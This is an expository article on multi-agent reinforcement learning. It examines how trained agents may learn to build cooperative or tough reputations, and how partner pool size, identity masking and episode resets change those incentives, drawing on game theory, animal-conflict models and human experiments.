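# Partner anonymity, partner diversity and episode resets as controls on whether AI agents learn to build reputations

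## How a trained agent can come to care about its reputation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI agents together in a shared environment, where each agent's rewards depend on its own actions and those of the others. Researchers use it to build systems that must act alongside other decision-makers, and to study how cooperation and conflict arise among agents whose interests only partly agree. Agents trained this way can learn to choose actions for their effect on how others will treat them later. For example, an agent may give up some reward to help a partner and later receive help from others who know about it. Another may fight over something minor so that later opponents give way.

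Both are cases of reputation-seeking, which means accepting a loss now because later partners will treat the agent better for it. Training only has to make the agent more likely to accept such losses because of the rewards that followed them. The agent doesn't need feelings about its standing or a concept of reputation.

### Rewards, episodes and memory

In the usual picture, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out at length, an agent keeps an internal state that summarises what it has observed so far. A policy, typically a neural network, turns that state into an action. The environment answers with a new observation and a reward, the agent updates its state, and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward:

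G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now is worth 0.86 today. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. Reputation-seeking depends heavily on γ because an agent has to give up reward now to build a reputation that benefits it later. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the later benefits of any goodwill or fear the agent has earned add nothing to its return.

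Agents train in episodes, each a complete game. When an episode ends, the environment resets and the agent typically clears its internal state, but the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, carry over to the next episode. The internal state therefore holds a short memory of who did what in the current game, while the weights, which change more slowly, come to reflect what has tended to earn reward across many games. The environment can also store a record of the past, such as a public score beside each agent's name.

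Resetting agents' reputations between episodes does not erase a learned disposition to build them, because that disposition is stored in the weights. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten agents in episodes of fifty steps. The environment paired agents at random, and in one of the games an agent could give up a small reward to give its partner a larger one. Every agent's opinion of every other went back to zero at the start of each episode, but the weights kept a learned way of judging partners and acting on those judgements. Agents trained with the team's method, COOPER, used what they had learned to rebuild cooperation in each episode. Agents trained on the same game with PPO, a standard algorithm with no machinery for reputation, ended up refusing to help.

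### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Most of the argument about reputation relies on two small games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) uses the payoffs below in a suite of test environments for multi-agent AI. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
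| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would each have earned by cooperating.

| Chicken | Partner yields | Partner stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| Agent stands firm | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

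Chicken is a game about a dispute over something both players want. Each does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Biologists call it the hawk-dove game, with "hawk" for standing firm and "dove" for yielding. An agent escalates when it chooses a harmful action in a dispute although a less harmful one was available, so two agents that both play hawk have escalated.

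An agent facing a soft partner gets the same payoffs in both games, 3 or 5. The games differ in the best response to a partner known to be hard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the best response is to defect too, which earns 1 instead of 0, while in Chicken it is to yield, which earns 2 instead of 0. An agent that every partner expects to defect therefore earns 1 a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an agent that every partner expects to stand firm earns 5 a round in Chicken. A reputation for toughness is others' belief that an agent will fight or retaliate even when giving way would earn it more, and in disputes like Chicken that belief directly raises the agent's payoff. A designer who sees agents fighting to look tough could start by checking whether the environment contains disputes with payoffs like Chicken's.

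### One mechanism, two reputations

Suppose agent A meets agent B in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and B cooperates. A could earn 5 by defecting, but it cooperates and earns 3. In the next round A meets C, which recognizes A, has a record of what A did to B, and cooperates only with agents that cooperated in the previous round. A and C both cooperate, and A earns 3 again. If A had defected in both rounds, C would have defected too and A would have earned 1 in the second. A now has a cooperative reputation, meaning that others believe it helps, keeps agreements or contributes its share.

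Now suppose the game is Chicken. A and B compete for a resource, and B stands firm. A could get 2 by yielding, but it fights and gets 0, so it has again given up 2. C also has a record of this, and C yields to agents that fought last time but stands firm against agents that backed down. When A meets C, A stands firm and earns 5. If A had backed down against B, C would have stood firm and A would have had to yield for 2.

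In both stories, C needs a way to recognise A, a memory of what A did, and a later meeting in which to act on that memory. If any of these is missing, A's sacrifice is wasted, whether it was a kindness or a fight. The number of later meetings A needs to recover its 2 points depends on the discount factor and the odds that C recognises A.

*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) models a biological counterpart to the Chicken story, in which an infinite population plays hawk-dove and no two individuals ever meet again. Some individuals are "eavesdroppers", which yield to an opponent that won its last encounter and fight one that lost. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning a resource worth v or losing a larger amount c, so each loses (c − v)/2 on average. Eavesdroppers still add an incentive to fight, because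 a winner's next opponent will back off if it is an eavesdropper. In the version of the model where each genotype produces a mixture of types, aggression and fights between hawks are both more common with eavesdroppers than without them. This increase disappears as the eavesdroppers' information about past fights worsens until it is no better than a coin toss. Baker and colleagues note the parallel with image scoring, a rule for cooperation under which individuals help those they have seen helping.

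This model describes evolving animals, and it does not show that a trained agent would learn to act on the incentive. For cooperation, at least, an experiment has tested whether ordinary learning algorithms find the incentive, and they mostly did not. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, had ten agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each. The agents used Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. A central observer labelled agents "good" if they cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones, a norm that theory favours. When cooperating gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up, evolutionary models had predicted about 70% cooperation, but the learners cooperated hardly more than under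 a useless norm that labelled everyone bad. Even when the partner gained ten times what the cooperator gave up, they reached only about 40%.

Most of these agents settled on defecting regardless of the partner's label. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that this happens because universal defection remains an equilibrium even under a good norm. When no agent acts on reputations, a good reputation brings no benefit, so no agent learns to build one. By the same reasoning, fighting at a loss should benefit an agent only if its partners' policies already respond to such fights. This is an inference, as few experiments directly measure a learned reputation for toughness.

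### Retaliation, reputation and habit

A trained agent that stands firm in a dispute, when it would have lost less by dropping it, may be seeking a reputation. Two other explanations fit the same behavior, and the remedy depends on which one is correct.

The agent may be retaliating within one relationship, where all the benefit comes from the partner it punished. One of the test bots of Agapiou and colleagues opens a repeated two-player game of Chicken by playing hawk. If the other player punishes it, the bot switches to tit-for-tat, copying that player's last move. An agent that punishes the bot can then take turns with it at playing hawk, and there is no audience. Economists and biologists call the cooperative version of this direct reciprocity.

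Indirect reciprocity, as *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) describes it, doesn't require the same two individuals to meet repeatedly, because the benefit comes from others who learn what happened. The review *Punishment* (2019) likewise separates two ways in which a human punisher can benefit. The target may change their behaviour, or a bystander who sees the punishment may decide not to cheat the punisher. In experiments the target seldom becomes more cooperative towards the punisher, according to *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game*, and this is one reason researchers have turned to reputation to explain punishment.

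The remaining possibility is a fixed habit that ignores the partner. Anastassacos and colleagues write an agent's policy as four entries, one for each combination of its own reputation (good or bad) and its opponent's. Each entry is either cooperate or defect, which gives sixteen possible rules. Two of these are fixed habits, always cooperate and always defect, because all four entries are the same. The other fourteen depend on the agent's own reputation, its opponent's, or both.

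It may not be possible to tell these apart by watching ordinary play. Agapiou and colleagues include a bot that plays dove until its partner plays hawk once, then plays hawk for the rest of the episode. Before its partner plays hawk, it behaves exactly like a bot that always plays dove, and afterwards exactly like one that always plays hawk. But an agent does best by playing hawk against the bot that always plays dove, playing dove against the one that always plays hawk, and not provoking the bot that retaliates.

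García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, note that tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation earn exactly the same while everyone cooperates, so selection does not preserve tit-for-tat. In their simulations, unconditional cooperators can accumulate by chance until defectors invade. A training population can therefore look cooperative even when many of its members have lost the tendency to retaliate that protected cooperation from defectors.

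*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) is harder to classify. The study trained 300 separate populations of six agents on Chicken. Each episode was a single round between random partners, and agents observed only their opponent's identity. Stable pecking orders formed, and which agent ranked highest varied from one population to the next. Agents in the middle of an order mostly played hawk against some opponents and dove against others, so their play depended on the opponent. Agents had no record of their opponents' other fights, which rules out reputation in the eavesdroppers' sense.

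Information about past rounds was stored in the weights, which the algorithm updated after every 512 episodes. Each episode lasted one round, so an agent's return never included the later deference that a fight might win. It therefore seems that the algorithm was not rewarding fights for their later benefits, and that each pair drifted into an arrangement which then held because an agent does better by yielding to a known hawk than by fighting it. Rachum and colleagues call these arrangements dominance relationships, which is a safer term here than "reputation".

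The classification matters because each behaviour depends on different information. Hiding names can stop strangers from learning what an agent did elsewhere. It has much less effect on retaliation within an unbroken match, because an agent can tell that its current partner has just attacked without knowing the partner's name. A fixed habit doesn't depend on information about the partner, so hiding names does not affect it until further training changes the weights.

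### What a designer can change

The partner pool is the set of agents that supply training partners. Together with the matching rule, it determines how often an agent meets the same partner again, or one that knows its record. Identity masking removes or blurs the signal that identifies an agent's partner. A reset erases the environment's state, an agent's memory or a public record, any of which could preserve effects of past interactions. The designer also decides how varied the partners are, from near-copies of a single policy to a broad mixture. The mix of partners can strongly affect how aggressive an agent becomes. For a game about claiming territory, Agapiou and colleagues trained a bot alongside others that received a special reward for attacking. The bot became very aggressive without receiving that reward.

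The designer wants to reduce fighting for show without losing cooperation. If C can no longer recognise A, A has no reason to fight B or help B to impress C. Researchers have measured the resulting loss of cooperation in Clean Up, a public-goods game.

Toughness is not always harmful. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) suggests that responders who always reject unfair offers gain a reputation as tough bargainers, and that fair offers then prevail in the long run. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* (2020) discusses an experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues in which people played a variant of hawk-dove, and credible reputations for fighting ability eventually reduced conflict. A fall in toughness is therefore a poor measure of success by itself, and the designer has to measure both fighting and cooperation.

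## Working out when fighting for a reputation pays

An agent that fights for a reputation gives up reward now and can recover it only if later opponents back off. Economists worked out when fighting is worthwhile by studying a shop that can start a price war. The first formal analysis concluded that it is never worthwhile if everyone knows when the game ends and what each side stands to gain. Later work found that a very small doubt reverses this conclusion.

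### The chain-store game

The economist Reinhard Selten posed the problem in 1978. A chain store has a branch in each of several towns, and in each town one rival may open a shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each sees everything that happened before. If a rival enters, the store either shares the market or fights a price war that hurts both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use the payoffs below, where a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1.

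| What happens in a town | Rival earns | Store earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | a |
| Rival enters, store shares | b | 0 |
| Rival enters, store fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Once a rival has entered, fighting leaves the store 1 worse off than sharing. Fighting in the early towns would be worth that loss only if it deterred later rivals. The last town has no later rivals, so the store shares there, and the last rival, foreseeing this, enters. In the second-last town, the store knows that the last rival will enter whatever happens now, so it gains nothing by fighting. It shares again, and the rival there enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the store never fights, however many towns there are.

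Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this prediction is odd, because a rival that has watched the store fight every previous entrant would still expect it not to fight. According to *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026), Selten also found the prediction implausible, because rivals who had seen several price wars would surely adjust.

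### How a slight doubt makes early fights worthwhile

Selten's argument depends on every rival being certain that the store loses by fighting. Kreps and Wilson remove that certainty by introducing a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing. The store knows which kind it is, but rivals can only judge from its record. A strong store always fights, so a store that shares even once reveals that it is weak, and every later rival enters. A weak store therefore has a reason to fight, because fighting can keep rivals unsure whether it is strong.

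The initial doubt can be tiny because each fight increases it. A rival that enters expects to earn b minus the probability of a fight, so it enters only if that probability is at most b. If b = 1/2, a rival that enters must think the chance of a fight is no more than half. If the store then fights, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence) at least doubles the probability that the store is strong. A belief that starts at one in a thousand can't double ten times without passing 1, so only a handful of rivals near the end can gain by testing the store. While more than ten towns remain, the rival stays out because even a weak store would certainly fight.

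If rivals initially see a one in ten chance that the store is strong, they stay out until only three towns are left. The next rival then enters, and a weak store fights it with probability 1/3. If the store fights, its reputation for being strong rises from 1/10 to 1/4, and the following rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it shares the market, the two remaining rivals both enter.

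Hardly anyone fights in this equilibrium, because hardly anyone enters while the threat is credible. Milgrom and Roberts find the same pattern in their model. As the rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, the probability that the threat deters a rival stays above some fixed level, while the probability of a price war goes to zero. A designer who only counts fights in a training log could therefore miss a strong reputation for toughness, which would be easier to see in how often other agents back off.

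In Milgrom and Roberts's model, rivals have a different doubt. The store always loses by fighting in any single town, but rivals allow for a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. This seems closer to multi-agent training, where a partner pool may really contain an agent that fights out of fixed habit. Kreps and Wilson report that fighting for reputation can survive with even less doubt, when every rival knows that the store is weak but isn't sure that the others know it.

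The result depends on how onlookers interpret a fight. Kreps and Wilson construct a two-town example in which the last rival takes a fight as evidence of weakness and enters, but stays out if the store shared the market, so the store has no reason to fight the first rival. They set this equilibrium aside as not very sensible, which is reasonable for rivals who think about motives. But trained partners respond in whatever way their training rewarded, so a designer would have to measure how they react to a fight instead of assuming that it deters them.

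The store's reputation can also deter entry when no other rivals are watching. Kreps and Wilson get the same equilibrium when a single rival has repeated chances to enter. This makes reputation harder to distinguish from the retaliation described earlier.

Kreps and Wilson also analyse a version in which both sides have a reputation at stake. The store is now unsure about the rival, which might be a kind that gains from entering even if it meets a fight. Each weak player then has only a small chance of giving in at each round, because giving in lowers its payoff for the rest of the game. Both may fight on even though they are almost certain to lose by it in the short run. Milgrom and Roberts suggest a real parallel in the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folgers coffee into eastern US markets against Maxwell House, which may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision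 not to enter New York City. In a population where every agent is learning, doubt on both sides is probably the more relevant case.

### A simple inequality

The same ingredients give a comparison that a designer can do on paper. It is an illustration, and not a law that anyone has measured in trained agents. A fight pays if

cost of the fight < V × D × q × M

V is how much better off the agent is when a later opponent leaves it alone instead of challenging it. D is the fall in the chance of a challenge once an opponent knows about the fight. q is the chance that a later opponent recognises the agent and knows what it did. M is the discounted number of later meetings, γ + γ² + … + γⁿ, where n is the number of meetings left before something wipes the reputation.

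The published models contain special cases of this. D and q are both 1, and M becomes γ/(1 − γ), if recognition is certain, one fight deters everyone and the game never ends. Dilmé and Kolb assume that a fight costs less than V × γ/(1 − γ), because a more expensive fight would lose money whenever it happened and however long the game lasted. At γ = 0.9 that ceiling is nine times V. Kreps and Wilson's weak store, which loses 1 by fighting and gains a from each deterred rival, gives in at the first entry if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1). Rearranging that condition gives the same formula.

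At the other extreme, q = 0 and fighting can't leave a defender better off than yielding. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes a population in which challengers can't observe a defender's past. Defenders who yield always do better than those who fight, so fighters mostly disappear, and then challengers who always take what they want spread.

Different design choices act on different factors:

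| Factor | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Cost of the fight | The environment's payoffs, such as how much damage a fight does |
| V, value of a deterred challenge | The environment's payoffs, such as how much an agent loses by yielding |
| D, fall in the chance of a challenge | The training population, since only partners that respond to an agent's record produce a fall |
| q, chance of recognition | Identity masking, public records, and the size of the partner pool if only witnesses remember |
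| M, discounted later meetings | Episode length, the discount factor, the matching rule, and resets that wipe records or memories |

Public signals that reveal an agent's type by other means can also reduce D, because they leave less for a fight to prove.

### Fighting and helping with numbers

Suppose two agents want the same patch of food. An agent that fights instead of walking away loses 3. Each later rival that leaves it alone is worth 2 to it, so V is 2. A rival that knows about the fight challenges it 30% of the time instead of 80%, so D is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten later meetings, M is 5.86. The later benefit of fighting is V × D × M × q, or 5.86q, which exceeds the loss of 3 only if q, the chance that a later rival knows about the fight, is above 0.51.

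The same agent can also give up a payoff of 1 to help a partner. If a known record of helping raises the chance that partners give help worth 2 by 0.5, it brings the same later gain, and helping is worthwhile whenever q, the chance of recognition, is above 0.17. When q is between 0.17 and 0.51, the agent has a reason to help but no reason to fight for a reputation.

Now add a reset that wipes every agent's record after three later meetings. M drops to 2.44.

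| | Later benefit | Fighting at cost 3 pays | Helping at cost 1 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten later meetings | 5.86q | if q is above 0.51 | if q is above 0.17 |
| Reset after three | 2.44q | never | if q is above 0.41 |

Even if partners always recognise the agent, it can no longer gain enough later to make up for what it loses by fighting. It can still make up for what it loses by helping, but this now requires partners to recognise it more than twice as often as before.

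With perfect recognition, a fight that costs 3 is worthwhile only if at least four more meetings follow, while help that costs 1 needs two. In an episode of known length, the incentive to fight therefore disappears before the incentive to help, and both are gone by the end.

Because the factors multiply, two moderate controls can have a severe combined effect. Suppose identity masking cuts the chance of recognition from 1 to 0.4. With ten later meetings, masking alone leaves a benefit of 2.34. The reset alone leaves 2.44. Either control by itself removes the reason to fight, but the benefit is still more than twice the cost of helping. Together they leave 0.98, just under the cost of helping, so the agent has no reason to fight or to help. A designer who adds the second control as a precaution loses the cooperation and gains nothing, because the first control had already removed the reason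 to fight.

These results assume that an agent loses more by fighting than by helping, which may not be true. If the two losses are swapped, so that an agent loses 1 by fighting and 3 by helping, then with a reset after three meetings, fighting is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.41 and helping is not worthwhile at any q. An agent might lose less by fighting if, for example, it is well equipped and attacks one that can barely hurt it.

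The Chicken and Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs that Agapiou and colleagues use also favour fighting. The sacrifice is 2 in both games, but a reputation for toughness then gains 3 (5 instead of 2), while a cooperative reputation gains 2 (3 instead of 1). If partners respond fully to what they know (D = 1) and γ is 0.9, then with one later meeting fighting is worthwhile when q is above 0.74, and cooperating isn't worthwhile at any q. With two later meetings, the thresholds are 0.39 for fighting and 0.58 for cooperating. In an environment that combined these two games, a designer who gradually weakened recognition would lose cooperation before fighting.

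The behaviour with the higher ratio of cost to V × D therefore disappears first as controls tighten. A designer can read the costs and V from the environment's payoffs, but D is harder to determine because it depends on policies that change during training.

The inequality is also a simplification that could mislead. It assumes that one act changes how partners behave at every remaining meeting. If an agent has to fight three times before anyone backs off, its later gains have to make up for the losses from all three fights. Even when agents have an incentive to fight, they may never learn to do so in training. The Q-learning agents of Anastassacos and colleagues mostly failed to find a cooperative equilibrium that rewarded good reputations. Agents may also keep fighting out of habit when it doesn't benefit them.

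### Whether onlookers make fighting more common

If a fight can deter later opponents, agents should be more willing to fight when others will learn about it. But those others can also use what they learn to avoid fights, so total fighting could go up or down. Biologists have modelled both effects together, with conflicting results.

In 2001 the biologist Rufus Johnstone published the first hawk-dove model with eavesdroppers, which yield to recent winners and fight recent losers. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports that many researchers had expected eavesdropping to reduce violence by letting animals avoid dangerous opponents. Johnstone instead found that it increased aggression, because a winner's reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource".

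The model of Baker and colleagues reduces to Johnstone's when opponents are unrelated, and their formulas make the size of the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the resource adds 3 to a player's payoff and losing a fight subtracts 4. Without eavesdroppers, the population settles at 75% hawks and 25% doves, and both sides fight in 56% of encounters. With eavesdroppers, hawks stay at 75%, eavesdroppers make up 21% and doves fall to 4%, and both sides fight in 72% of encounters. The eavesdroppers have replaced most of the doves, and unlike doves they fight about half the time.

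A hawk's next opponent fights back with probability 0.96 if the hawk has just lost and 0.75 if it has just won. The difference, 0.21, is D in the inequality and equals the share of eavesdroppers in the population. Winning rather than losing therefore adds 0.75 to the hawk's expected payoff from its next encounter, a quarter of the resource's value.

Baker and colleagues then let animals meet relatives more often than they would by chance. Relatedness runs from 0, when opponents are random, to 1, when an animal meets only its own genotype. Escalated fights generally remain more common with eavesdroppers than without. When each genotype has a single fixed strategy, however, eavesdropping can reduce fighting, but only if the cost of losing is close to the value of the resource, eavesdroppers make many mistakes, and relatedness is moderate. At high relatedness, doves take over and no animals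 fight.

A training pool of copies of one policy somewhat resembles a population of close relatives, but whether it discourages fighting in the same way may depend on the training method. Relatedness makes animals peaceful in this model because a genotype that fights its own copies leaves fewer descendants. Evolutionary population training, which replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones, could produce a similar pressure if copies mostly met each other. An ordinary reinforcement learner that treats its opponent as part of the environment does not count the opponent's losses as its own, even if the opponent is an exact copy.

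Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007), in *Social Eavesdropping*, reach the opposite conclusion to Johnstone by changing what a fight reveals. In Johnstone's model, two hawks have an even chance of winning, so a victory gives no information about strength. In theirs, each animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's, and the stronger animal always wins. Fighting harms both animals, and harms them more when they are evenly matched. An animal fights only if its strength exceeds a threshold.

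They then put animals in groups of three. Two fight while the third watches, and the watcher then challenges the loser. Animals that have won their first fight can then decide whether to challenge another winner. A weak animal now has good reason to avoid an opponent it has seen win, because that opponent is probably stronger. In their model, an animal that has lost to the loser of the first fight never challenges that fight's winner, since it can't win.

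The effect can be large. In the limiting case where the cost of a fight does not depend on the animals' relative strength, the share of animals willing to fight a stranger is 1/(1 + 2c), where c is the cost of a fight relative to the value of winning. The share willing to fight an observed winner, after winning a first fight of their own, is 1/((1 + 2c)(1 + 4c)). When the cost equals the value of winning, these shares are one in three and one in fifteen. If all animals are equally strong, watching does not change the thresholds.

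Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt attribute the reversal mainly to variation in strength, and they expect the reduction to shrink if the stronger animal wins less reliably. But it also matters that they consider only animals already strong enough to fight a stranger, and don't let that threshold fall when bystanders are present. Their model could show no effect or a reduction, but it could not show animals picking extra first fights to impress a watcher, which is the behaviour a designer would worry about. The model is better evidence that onlookers avoid proven winners than that an audience reduces fighting overall.

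They cite some support from elsewhere. A 2003 model by Richard McElreath also found less fighting with reputations than without. Male Siamese fighting fish are more willing to fight males they have seen lose than males they have seen win, and green swordtails that have watched a fight are less likely to start or escalate one with the winner. The fish experiments show that observers respond to what they see, which makes D greater than zero for these animals, but not whether fighters become more aggressive in response. The model with varying strength also fits the human experiment discussed in *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?*, in which reputations for fighting ability reduced conflict.

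For trained agents, it matters whether a fight reveals strength or only willingness to fight. In the Chicken payoffs above, two agents that both stand firm each get 0 and neither wins. Onlookers learn only that both were willing to fight, so the argument that watching helps the weak avoid the strong doesn't apply, and Johnstone's model fits better. In an environment where agents differ in health, equipment or skill, the record of a fight also helps later opponents avoid contests they would lose. Hiding that record would remove some of the reason to fight to impress onlookers, but it could also cause fights between agents that would otherwise have avoided each other.

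## Choosing how partners are matched and how large the pool is

The matching rule largely determines whether an agent later meets partners whose behaviour its earlier actions changed. A designer can pair two agents for a whole episode, then keep or change the pairing for the next one. The designer can also redraw partners within an episode, as often as every round.

If pairs stay together for the whole episode, an agent can retaliate or build trust, but it has no third party with whom to build a reputation. Drawing a new partner for each episode doesn't change this within the episode, though the agent's weights then adapt to the whole pool instead of one partner. Redrawing partners within an episode spreads the remaining rounds across the pool, so how an agent treats one partner can affect how another treats it. Rotating learners through copies of an environment also changes who meets whom,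 and works partly as a reset.

### How often the same two agents meet

If all N agents in a pool pair up at random every round, an agent meets its current partner again in the next round with probability 1/(N − 1). Over the next ten rounds, it meets that partner 10/(N − 1) times on average.

| Pool size | Same partner next round | Expected repeat meetings in ten rounds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
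| 2 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 4 | 33% | 3.3 | 98% |
| 6 | 20% | 2 | 89% |
| 14 | 7.7% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |

If agents recognise each other but share no information, only the partner that witnessed an act can respond to it. In a pool of N agents, the chance q that a later opponent knows what the agent did is therefore 1/(N − 1). In the earlier food example with ten later meetings, q had to exceed 0.51 for fighting to be worthwhile and 0.17 for helping. So fighting is worthwhile only in a pool of two, while helping is worthwhile in pools of up to six. A designer could remove the reason to fight and keep the reason to help by choosing a pool of four or six, but only where an agent loses more by fighting than by helping.

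Whether a pool counts as large also depends on the discount factor γ. Wolitzky's survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), uses (1 − γ)N, where N is the pool size, to measure how rarely each pair meets within the period that matters to the players. A pool of 14 gives 1.4 at γ = 0.9 but 0.14 at γ = 0.99. When the value is small, agents that recognise each other can treat the pool as a set of separate two-player games and retaliate only against the partner that cheated them.

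### How one defection spreads through an anonymous pool

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, the economist Michihiro Kandori (1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation under random matching with hidden identities, even when each member knows only its own experience. An agent can therefore have reason to care about later partners even though none of them can know what it did.

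The mechanism is "contagious" punishment, in which every agent cooperates until it experiences a defection, then defects against everyone. For example, a pool of six agents might play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Duffy and Ochs (2008) used in an experiment in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*. Two cooperators earn 20 each, two defectors earn 10 each, and a defector that meets a cooperator earns 30 while the cooperator earns 0. After each round there is a 90% chance of another.

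1. Agent A defects against agent B and earns 30 instead of 20. B will now defect too.
2. In the next round, A and B meet each other again with probability 1/5, and the defection spreads no further. Otherwise each meets a cooperator, and four agents are now defecting.
3. Once four agents are defecting, the last two cooperators meet each other with probability 1/5. Otherwise both meet defectors, and all six agents defect from then on.

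The whole pool is defecting after an average of three and a half rounds. If A keeps defecting, its expected payoffs in the first five rounds are 30, 26, 19.6, 13.2 and 10.9, compared with 20 in each round from cooperating. Its expected total for the whole game is about 145, compared with 200 if it had never defected. A loses by defecting even though no other agent ever identifies it as the cause.

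B must also be willing to pass the defection on. Cooperating for one more round would slow the collapse, but B would earn 10 less in that round whichever partner it met. The delay would earn B only about 5 more in later rounds, so B defects.

With other payoffs, B might hold back and leave A's defection unpunished, so Kandori's proof requires that players lose enough by cooperating with a defector. Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) removed this requirement, as Harry Pei's lecture slides explain (*Lecture 16*, 2023). Ellison added a random signal that every player sees after each round. Depending on the signal, players either carry on punishing or all cooperate again in an amnesty. Amnesties make the collapse of cooperation less damaging, so B has less to gain by slowing it. They also restore cooperation after mistakes, so Ellison's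 version withstands small amounts of noise, whereas under Kandori's rule a single accidental defection eventually ends all cooperation.

As the pool grows, the punishment takes longer to reach A. A expects a payoff of about 162 from defecting in a pool of 14, compared with 145 in a pool of six. A rough calculation that treats the spread of defection as smooth suggests that defecting becomes the better choice somewhere between 100 and 150 agents. Deterrence weakens slowly because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so doubling the pool delays the punishment by only about one round. Wolitzky's general condition is that (1 − γ) log N must be small. Larger pools also make B less willing to punish, because B has more remaining cooperation to lose. Duffy and Ochs checked both A's incentive to defect and B's willingness to punish under their payoffs, and found that cooperation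 could be an equilibrium in every even-numbered pool from 2 to 30.

Contagion can work without names or records, but agents have to remember earlier rounds. If they forget each round before the next begins, a defection in one round can't lead them to defect in the next.

### Theorems that point in opposite directions

A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved one for pools of strangers who keep no records and can't communicate, in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*. It covers nearly all games, not only the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their strategies are more complicated than contagion. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a single player is allowed to defect for a stretch of rounds while all the others cooperate.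 If another player also defects, the others can detect statistically that there are two defectors instead of one.

The folk theorem fixes the size of the pool and then assumes that every player is patient enough and fully rational. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) allows for some players who always take the same action. If each player has even a small independent chance of being a committed defector, cooperation in the anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma collapses once the pool is large enough, however patient the players are. A rational player who always defects looks like one more committed defector. One more defector is hardly noticeable in a large pool, so the others' behaviour can't depend on it much and the player has little reason to cooperate. This result seems more relevant to training than the folk theorem when a large pool contains scripted bots or agents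 with fixed habits.

Wolitzky reports that cooperation also collapses among players who recognise their partners if (1 − γ)N is large, because each pair then meets rarely. Letting partners exchange opinions about everyone else before they play can restore it.

Noisy observation can have a similar effect. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) show in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that when one player's action barely changes what the others observe, play in every round must be close to an equilibrium of the game played once. The result could apply to a large group drawing on a shared resource if agents see only a noisy total, but it doesn't apply directly to random pairs in which each agent sees exactly what its partner did.

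Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that cooperation is impossible if the information that the players' signals can carry about their actions, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − γ. A designer who adds agents to a shared environment without giving the agents more information about each other therefore weakens cooperation.

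One-shot play leads everyone to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it can produce a mix of yielding and standing firm. With the payoffs that Agapiou and colleagues use, the two choices earn the same when half of all opponents yield. If agents can't tell opponents apart and settle at that point, both sides stand firm in a quarter of encounters. Agents could therefore still fight often in a pool large enough to remove every reputational incentive.

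### Experiments with partners and strangers

These theorems show which patterns of behaviour could sustain themselves, but not which ones people or learning algorithms will find. Duffy and Ochs tested which ones people find, using 344 students in 28 sessions. In some sessions each student kept the same anonymous partner for a whole game, while in others the computer drew a new partner from the room after every round. Payoffs were in cents, and a typical session lasted about a hundred rounds, divided into several games.

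In the very first round, groups of 14 cooperated 48% of the time with fixed partners and 43% with changing ones, which is not a significant difference. By the second half of the sessions, the gap had widened to 63% and under 5%. Over all rounds, the rates were 54.9% and 7.5%.

Smaller groups did little to increase cooperation among strangers. In groups of six, the cooperation rate was 50.5% in fixed pairs and 14.9% among strangers, and the strangers' rate did not differ significantly from that in groups of 14. A cooperative equilibrium existed in both group sizes, but people didn't reach it. The Q-learning agents of Anastassacos and colleagues similarly failed to reach a cooperative equilibrium.

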